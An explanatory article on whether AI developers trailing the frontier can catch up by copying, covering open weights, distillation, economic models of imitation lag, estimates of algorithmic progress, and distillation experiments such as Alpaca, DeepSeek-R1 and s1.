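# Catching up in AI by copying: published methods, open weights and leaders' inputs

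## What followers can copy from AI leaders, and what stays hidden

Economic historians have long asked whether latecomers can catch up by imitation. In artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether firms and states that trail the leading developers can reach the same capabilities by copying methods, building on other people's models or getting the same machines and people. The *frontier* is the highest level of performance that any AI model has reached so far, and a *leader* is whoever sets it. A *follower* reaches a given level after a leader has shown it, and the follower's *lag* is the time between the two. Most of the leaders are American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the evidence about followers comes from China.

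The dispute over copying reached the general public in January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests about four months after o1 appeared. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from its model Claude, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. One of the accused firms, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 that July. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) judged it close to the best American models but not quite equal to them. US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying on an industrial scale in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Beijing denied the accusation. On 16 November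 the Commerce Department extended its export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to named countries, to cover large-scale remote use of such chips by Chinese companies in data centres abroad, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between them, called weights or parameters, determine what the model produces from an input. Training is the search for good values for these weights. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Development has several overlapping stages.

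Developers first gather text, code and images from the public internet, license some material, pay people to write more, and use existing models to generate still more. Then they remove duplicates and junk and decide in what proportions to mix the rest. The leading firms disclose very little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of disclosure and found that training data and training *compute*, the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), were among the most opaque topics. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that drop may be an artefact, since the team had rewritten its indicators and added companies new to the index, but some of it reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed the training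 compute of its flagship model in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025.

In *pre-training*, the model processes this material and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a *base model*, which has learned a lot about language and the world but is not yet much use as an assistant. The run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

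The general principle behind leading AI models has been public for years. Google published the transformer, the network design most of these models are based on, in 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model the following year with its paper, weights and code. Leaders have since disclosed fewer details. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months and offered GPT-3 only as a service, according to Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*. Even firms that release their weights now explain less about their models. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

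*Post-training* makes the base model usable. Developers show it worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually apply *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. A set of tasks together with its scoring procedure is an RL *environment*. Developers share RL algorithms fairly freely, and followers have contributed some of them, such as DeepSeek's GRPO. But the leaders mostly do not share their environments or the many settings that keep a long RL run from going wrong. This now hinders imitators more, because capability gains in 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

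Developers test their models between rounds of post-training. Companies publish more about this stage than about the others because they like to publish benchmark scores. But Wan and colleagues found that many of the results came with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A follower therefore knows the leaders' scores but can't tell exactly how much ability they reflect.

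At *deployment*, the developer connects the model to filters, web search and other tools and offers it to customers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The model's answers then become public, because a leader cannot sell the product while withholding them. The firm keeps private what it learns about how customers use the model, and outsiders know very little about the systems it runs only internally. A follower who copies the product on sale may therefore be copying something its maker has already improved on.

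A few developers publish nearly everything, and their releases best show what the others leave out. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the final weights of their models, the training text, the code that cleaned it, the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the post-training data, the evaluation code and the training logs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release for a model trained on AMD chips, with weights from every major stage. Even these releases don't give followers everything. The Olmo team needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million to rent, to take its 32-billion-parameter model from the start of training to evaluation. Those figures largely cover applying the team's best recipe and exclude the work of finding it.

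### The routes to imitation, and what each leaves out

The cheapest way for a follower to copy a leader is to read its papers, technical reports and product announcements and rebuild the method. Sometimes an outline is enough. When Google's laboratory DeepMind first showed AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the broad features of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2, using perhaps half the training compute. In such cases, rivals also learn that the thing can be done, which helps them decide where to put their effort.

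Papers mostly leave out failures. A report describes the design that worked but rarely the dozens that did not, so a follower must spend money to find out again which ones fail. Company spending is consistent with this. Epoch AI reports that most compute at AI companies goes to experiments rather than final training runs, and that the same is true of the Chinese followers MiniMax and Zhipu AI. If reading papers had spared these two companies the search, we would expect final runs to dominate their budgets. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of their experiments are surely original research.

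Downloading weights saves far more. *Open weights* are trained parameters that anyone may download, run and modify, usually under a licence. Most such releases omit the training data and the full training code, so Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, distinguish them from open-source AI in the strict sense. They give the example of the many Chinese laboratories that built their first models on Meta's Llama after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The downloader gets the product of a pre-training run it might not have been able to afford, but not the means of making the next one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the weights as "only the *final* artifacts" of a recipe and a development pipeline.

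A follower who experiments on a model without knowing its training data may also draw the wrong lesson about which training method works. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the training text already contained a test's questions, RL with spurious rewards can raise the model's score on that test as much as RL with true rewards.

Training a model on a leader's outputs is called *distillation*. A strong model, the teacher, answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and a developer trains another model, the student, on the results. Epoch AI points out that the word originally had a narrower meaning. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then draws one token, and in strict distillation the student learns to reproduce all of the probabilities. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training minimises −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed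 over the vocabulary, at every position in the text. Customers of a closed model normally see only the token y that the teacher drew, so their student trains on −log q(y) instead. Averaged over many draws from p, the two quantities are equal. A student can therefore in principle learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs more examples because each one carries less information. Most current writing calls both methods "distillation".

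A November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used text-only distillation. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of November 2026. Qwen2.5-72B already had 72 billion trained parameters, so distillation on this scale adds skills to a base model that somebody has already paid to train. It may not replace the later stages of training either. Epoch AI, following the researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale RL, in which the student learns from its own trial and error, so followers will probably need their own environments and RL infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic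 restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. The practice is not limited to China, though. Tom's Hardware relays a newspaper claim that the American firm Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

A follower can also seek the same chips, data or staff as the leader. Chinese companies have used computing power from Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm with Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Data owners can license the same data to more than one buyer. Researchers change employers, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, and they know about some of the failed experiments that no paper lists. But access to chips doesn't include the software and experienced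 engineers needed to keep thousands of them working on one job, and even the well-documented Olmo run lost time to crashes. Recruits also arrive without their old employer's code, data and computing cluster.

Followers can also steal trade secrets or model weights. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA did a week after the company opened them to academics in February 2023.

### Three things that "catching up" can mean

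Disputes about copying often lump together achievements that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is matching an old capability cheaply, which happens routinely. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the institute's measurements, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Much of the excitement over R1 was also about cost. The famous $5.6 million figure covered only the chip time for a single training run of DeepSeek's V3 model, and none of the research before it. Old capabilities also become cheaper for the leaders who first reached them, so a low price alone is not evidence that a follower has gained ground.

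Keeping a constant distance requires more, because the follower must keep improving as fast as the leader. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of around three months in October 2025 and four months for the period since January 2026. For skill at cyberattack and defence alone, its October 2026 estimate was six to seven months. If the leader speeds up, a follower can keep the same lag in months and still fall further behind in capability. If the leader's capability at time t is L(t), a follower with a constant lag τ is at L(t − τ), so the difference in capability is roughly τ multiplied by the leader's rate of progress.

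To overtake the leaders, a follower has to do something nobody has done yet, so it has nothing to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher model. Epoch AI takes a similar view of replicated methods: they mainly help a firm with little compute catch up, and it has a chance of overtaking only if it innovates faster itself. Copying can still help indirectly, because a follower that has caught up at low cost has money and chips left to try new ideas from near the frontier. How much this helps depends on whether followers gain more from copying than leaders do, since leaders read followers' papers and can download their weights too. If a method helps both sides equally, a leader with ten times the compute keeps that advantage.

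## Models of why a follower's lag can persist

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, introduced a simple equation for the speed of copying. They started from the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted productive new methods earlier than other farmers, and proposed two models of how the techniques in use lag behind the best techniques known.

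In the first, practice is simply w years behind knowledge, so that A(t) = T(t − w), and w shrinks as managers become better educated. This is a constant lag. Nelson and Phelps found it unsatisfactory, partly because people should hurry more when the techniques they haven't yet adopted are more profitable. Their second model therefore makes the speed of copying depend on how much there is left to copy:

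dA/dt = Φ(T − A)

In the AI version of the model, A is the follower's capability and T is the leader's, which grows at a constant rate λ. Φ is the speed of copying. It depends on education in the original model, but here it depends on anything that helps or hinders imitation, including skilled engineers, chips and how much the leaders disclose. Capability is often measured in *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data.

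### Why the gap stops closing

Dividing the equation by A gives the follower's growth rate, Φ(T/A − 1). A follower far behind grows very fast. If Φ is 2 a year and the follower has a quarter of the leader's level, its growth rate is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 a year. At half the leader's level, the rate has fallen to 2. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron had already described this advantage of backwardness in industrial latecomers. The advantage wears off as the follower gets closer, and the gap stops closing once the follower's growth rate has fallen to the leader's. At that point Φ(T/A − 1) = λ, which rearranges to

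A/T = Φ/(Φ + λ).

To turn this ratio into a lag, we ask how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. The leader's level τ years ago was T·e^(−λτ). Setting this equal to A gives

τ = ln(1 + λ/Φ)/λ.

As a purely illustrative example, let λ = 2 a year, so that the leader's level multiplies by about 7.4 annually, and let Φ = 2. The follower then settles at half the leader's level, with a lag of ln 2/2 = 0.35 years, or about 4 months. If Φ is only 1, the follower settles at a third of the leader's level, with a lag of about 6.6 months. Halving the speed of copying therefore lengthens the lag by about two and a half months, after which the lag stays constant.

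In this model, the lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability widens. If the leader speeds up to λ = 4 while Φ stays at 2, the lag falls from about 4 months to 3.3, but the leader's level rises from twice the follower's to three times. Under the first Nelson-Phelps model, the lag would not change, so observing lags when leaders accelerate is one way to tell which model is closer to the truth.

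Can such a follower ever draw level? The full solution of the equation is

A(t) = [Φ/(Φ + λ)]·T(t) + c·e^(−Φt),

where c depends on where the follower started. The second term dies away, and with it any trace of a late start. The first term stays below T(t) for as long as λ is above zero. Only if the leader stops does the fraction become 1, and even then the follower approaches the leader gradually. With Φ = 2 and a follower at half the leader's level on the day the leader stops, the follower has about 93 per cent of that level a year later. With Φ = 1 and a start at a third, it has about 75 per cent. Catching up with a stationary leader thus takes longer than the original lag, a pattern that also appears in the AI Futures Project's estimates, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports as a lead of four to eight months and about a year for a rival to catch up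 if the leader halted.

Nelson and Phelps called their models partial and "excessively simple". The models assume that T grows regardless of what the follower does, and that the follower invents nothing. Later economists dropped the second assumption by adding the follower's own research. If that research alone would make the follower grow at rate g, the equation becomes dA/dt = gA + Φ(T − A), and the follower settles at A/T = Φ/(Φ + λ − g). With λ = 2, Φ = 2 and g = 1, it reaches two thirds of the leader's level and the lag drops to about 2.4 months. On these assumptions, copying narrows the gap but can't close it unless g equals λ, which means the follower's own research would be enough to make it grow as fast as the leader.

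### Why cheaper training also helps the leader

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, which seems to favour followers. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from such figures and ask who benefits. They combine cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms into a single quantity, the performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute.

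When this quantity rises, a given capability costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given budget also buys more capability, which they call the *performance effect*. The leader, with the largest budget, uses the same improvement to reach capabilities nobody has had before.

They illustrate this with three developers: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. One round of efficiency gains allows the large investor to do so, a second allows the company to, and a third allows the individual to. By then the large investor and the company have both moved well past X, and the three are still in the same order.

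The example assumes that everyone's spending is constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains and that nobody can use a model trained by somebody else. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Relaxing the first two favours leaders, who have raised their spending faster than others (GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million by 2023) and who increasingly keep their algorithms secret. Relaxing the third favours followers, because anyone who downloads released weights or steals unreleased ones skips the cost of training.

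Followers can also catch up on measures that have a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader who spends a hundred times more on that task today gains almost nothing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It compares a developer with a fixed budget to one whose budget grows exponentially, and gives both the same improvements in hardware and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure without a limit, it does so only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective training compute. That growth is extremely slow, and most unlimited measures that people care about grow faster.

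Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch of work. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, she will notice less and less difference between the cheap model and the expensive one. Her colleague wants to give the model the longest task it can finish with a tolerable error rate, and for him the expensive model's advantage keeps growing.

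The same test results can suggest both that a follower has caught up and that it still lags. Suppose the leader scores 95 per cent on a test and the follower 90, and some years later they score 99.5 and 99. The gap has shrunk from five points to half a point, but the follower still makes twice as many mistakes. Closing the remaining gap could take roughly 90 times more training compute, which is what Fogelson and colleagues estimate is needed to halve a model's error rate. Whether the follower has caught up depends on how much those extra mistakes matter. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small advantage can be worth a great deal in litigation or algorithmic trading, where one side wins what the other loses.

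### How fast existing capabilities get cheaper

The strength of the access effect depends on how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a follower with a tenth of the compute that the leader used must wait ln 10/ln r years, which is about 25 months at r = 3 and under seven months at r = 60. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that published estimates cover this whole range.

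The lowest and oldest of these estimates comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model relating performance to training compute and date for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold fall per year. Its data concern pre-training and end before reasoning models appeared, so the figure is best read as a historical rate.

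The method also treats every laboratory as having equally good algorithms at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is "clearly false". He adds that, according to a critique by Parker Whitfill, true progress could be up to nine times slower, and calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first puts 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, a method that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model. It then assumes that a model's capability is k·log F + b, where F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share a recipe, and the data included three such families,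 all from Meta's Llama series, with twelve models in total. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, b can be calculated for every other model, and among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Almost everything here depends on k. Llama 2 alone implies a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone implies a factor of 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

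The highest estimate comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes frontier progress (how far better algorithms raise the highest capability) from *catch-up* progress (how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls). Catch-up is easier to measure. For each of thirteen scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher tracked how the least training compute needed to reach that score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

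| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute | Wait for a follower with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023, pre-training only | about 3× | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | models at the frontier, without distilled ones | about 6× (1–50×) | 15 months |
| MIRI post, median | cheapest models of 2023–2025 | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI post, weighted average | cheapest models of 2023–2025 | about 60× | 7 months |

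The spread is partly due to the three studies measuring different things. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis because a student's training compute leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Including them makes sense when measuring catch-up progress, because followers do learn from existing models. The MIRI post also includes all the gains from post-training in newer models but leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer, so it understates the cost of recent models for anyone who must also run them.

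The rest of the spread is noise. The MIRI method selects the model that used the least compute at each level, so it is likely to pick any model whose compute has been underestimated. The researcher found and corrected several such errors, but the rates for individual scores still run from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, which cannot all describe the same process. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, objected to this spread in the comments and added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. The average was still 44-fold and the median unchanged without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two unusually inefficient models that Shah had first suspected of producing the result. He agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. He and the researcher also forecast how far the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model's score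 would fall by September 2026. The researcher's central guess was 20-fold and Shah's was about 13-fold.

Ho's best guess for software progress, including post-training, is a tenfold fall per year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. A figure near ten seems reasonable, but the evidence is too weak to rule out five or twenty.

### Methods that work best at large scale

All of these estimates assume that an improvement multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations, such as better optimisers and activation functions, saved less than half the compute, and the saving was about the same at every model size tested.

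The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM, the type of network the transformer replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The advantage of the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule also grew with scale. Developers who follow it spend more of their compute on training data and less on making the model bigger than they would under an earlier rule by Kaplan and colleagues. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the difference grows as models get larger.

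These results, extrapolated to the typical compute of notable models in 2023 (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP), imply that developers needed 3,360 times less compute than they would have with LSTMs. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold. A university group with much less compute than Google would therefore have gained far less from the same papers, even if it copied every published improvement.

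Suppose a method's efficiency gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If a follower becomes 20 times more efficient by copying the method, a leader with ten times the compute becomes 40 times more efficient. The leader's advantage in effective compute then grows from tenfold to twentyfold, even though both use the same method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* sketches an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to exploit them. A follower below that threshold would gain nothing from copying.

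Small developers may not recognise a method whose main benefit appears only at large scale, because in a small experiment it looks like a minor improvement or a step backwards. From leaders' published work, followers can learn the technical details of such methods and also which ideas held up in large training runs that they couldn't have paid for themselves.

Gundlach and colleagues' results call for caution. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Ho describes the jump from these experiments to frontier scale as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The experiments included no reinforcement learning and no changes in training data, which Ho thinks may be the main source of recent progress. The direction of cause is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale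 because the field was scaling up. If so, a follower forced to work with little compute might find methods suited to small scale.

How much scale-dependence holds a follower back also depends on how much compute the follower has. It is a serious obstacle for universities, start-ups and most governments. The MIRI post cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, nearly 300 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 3,360-fold gain, so DeepSeek can get most of the transformer's benefit. For the largest Chinese laboratories, scale-dependence matters only to the extent that newer methods need even more compute than they have.

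### When copying narrows the gap

Suppose a new method multiplies the leader's effective compute by m_L and the follower's by m_F. If the leader had R times the follower's effective compute before, it has R × m_L/m_F times as much afterwards. The gap narrows only if m_F is larger than m_L, i.e. if copying the method helps the follower more than using it helps the leader.

Followers do best when a leader publishes or leaks something it has used for a long time, because the follower gets the full benefit and the leader gains nothing new. But the follower then has old methods, and whether it has narrowed the gap depends on what the leader has found in the meantime. If followers publish methods that work best at large scale, leaders may benefit more than the inventors. Distillation seems to favour followers more clearly, because a stronger model gains less from training on a weaker model's answers.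 Even so, leaders can distil their own models into cheaper ones without having to get past anyone's access restrictions.

The estimates above don't establish this asymmetry, in which followers benefit more, because they come from different methods. They put the yearly fall in compute requirements at sixfold at the frontier and 16-fold or 60-fold for those catching up. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tried something close to the MIRI method on their own data, they got a median of about tenfold, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold. The difference between ten and six is far smaller than the uncertainty in either.

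The Nelson-Phelps equation cannot settle the matter either, since nobody observes Φ directly. An economist who sees a lag of about 4 months behind a leader growing at λ = 2 can infer that Φ = 2 only by assuming that the follower does no research of its own. A follower with Φ = 1 and its own research running at g = 1 also settles at half the leader's level, with the same lag. The two would look identical for years, but if all copying then ended, the first would stop where it stood, while the second would go on growing at a rate of 1 a year. Telling them apart requires taking the copied material away and seeing what changes, for instance by training the same model with and without a stronger model's outputs.

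## Experiments in training a model on another model's outputs

An early and influential experiment of this kind, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), cost less than $600. The team started from LLaMA 7B, Meta's newly released base model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with examples from a set of 175 human-written tasks to generate 52,000 similar tasks with answers, which cost under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these outputs took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

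Five of the student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89. Taori and colleagues called this evaluation preliminary and warned that Alpaca seemed especially prone to making up facts, even compared to its teacher. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city stopped being the capital in 1974.

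Vicuna was another imitation model. Its developers claimed that it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry came to believe that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

### Style without knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that belief two months after Alpaca. The researchers collected ChatGPT answers that users had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this imitation data to fine-tune three base models: GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion). About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, again without knowing which model wrote which answer.

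The workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But scores on standard tests of knowledge and programming hardly rose, and more imitation data sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 afterwards, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Using larger base models raised scores steadily.

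The imitators had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did the same 13 per cent of the time, and the imitator with the most data did so 81 per cent of the time. Two separate ChatGPT answers to the same question agree on this 83 per cent of the time. Asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, the best imitator wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge easily miss such errors. The team also tried GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends.

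In the same experiment, copying one narrow skill worked much better than the failed attempt to copy everything, and it took far less data. The team had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, and trained LLaMA 13B on these alone. The model's score on Natural Questions rose from 20 to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues explained both results by arguing that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to draw on that knowledge. Their imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of a base model's pre-training data, so it could add little of the knowledge LLaMA lacked. It might even do harm, because training a model to answer confidently about facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. They concluded that followers would need either better base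 models or an unwieldy amount of imitation data. They also acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data, and that a follower might get further by using the leader's model to score answers during reinforcement learning.

The study's conclusion about broad imitation is convincing for the models of 2023, but imitation could still work for a follower with a good base model. According to the paper, a developer whose base model is as competent as a rival's can easily copy the rival's behaviour. By 2025 followers had much better base models and a new kind of output to copy.

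### Copying worked reasoning

Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This text, known as a reasoning trace, includes intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts. A student model trained on these traces learns from the teacher's steps as well as its final answer, and a single problem provides thousands of tokens of training text.

DeepSeek tried this at scale and described the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained its large base model, V3-Base, by RL alone, with rewards for correct final answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, up from 15.6 per cent before the training. Further rounds of fine-tuning and RL turned the same base model into R1. To make the training set for its student models, DeepSeek sampled several solutions per problem from a partly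 trained version of R1 and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. It then added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.

The full set had 804,745 examples, three quarters of them in mathematics and programming. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as in the largest set used by Gudibande and colleagues. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on the set, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and two from Meta's Llama series. It did not use reinforcement learning on any of them.

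The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME 2024 is a 30-problem competition for strong American secondary-school students. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored about 70 per cent. For comparison, the table includes GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024 that answers without a long chain of thought.

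| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Teacher, R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

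The 32-billion-parameter student came within about 7 points of its teacher on AIME, 3 on MATH-500 and 9 on GPQA, with about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on GPQA. This is roughly what we should expect if training on traces teaches methods better than facts. School mathematics requires long, careful working but relatively few facts, whereas GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, which such a small model has little room to store.

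These results are more consistent with the earlier study than they appear. DeepSeek's training set was very large, but it concentrated on the same kinds of problem as the tests, so the experiment resembles the earlier study's successful imitation on Natural Questions more than its unsuccessful attempt at imitation across all tasks. The narrow skill was more valuable this time, because step-by-step reasoning helps with a wide range of problems in mathematics, science and programming, while skill at answering trivia questions from Wikipedia helps with little else.

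Some of the students' success could come from having seen the test questions in training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a filter that removed any training text sharing ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution, but says that paraphrases could have got through. The teacher, at least, was not relying only on memorised answers, since it also solved 75 per cent of the problems in the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training.

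### A thousand examples

Soon after R1 appeared, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked in *s1* how little data a student model needs. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and all questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining examples across 50 fields, favouring those with long traces.

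Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0, its MATH-500 score from 84.0 to 92.6 and its GPQA score from 49.0 to 56.6. The team also made the model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning whenever it was about to stop, which often led it to correct a mistake. This raised the AIME score to 56.7, close to the 60.0 the team measured for Gemini.

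DeepSeek's student of the same size had learned from 800 times as many examples. If we take Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting point for both, training on a thousand examples produced about half of DeepSeek's improvement on AIME and over four fifths of its improvement on MATH-500. The comparison is rough because the two students had different teachers and DeepSeek started from the base version of the Qwen model, but it suggests that returns diminish steeply and that additional examples matter most for the hardest problems.

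Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a thousand examples had such a large effect because the model had already picked up the ability to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pre-training data, and fine-tuning merely activated it. They graded only 53.6 per cent of the traces in the set as reaching the right answer, which supports this idea because it suggests that the student probably learned a way of working more than it learned solutions. But the choice of examples mattered a great deal, since a thousand chosen at random gave an AIME score of only 36.7.

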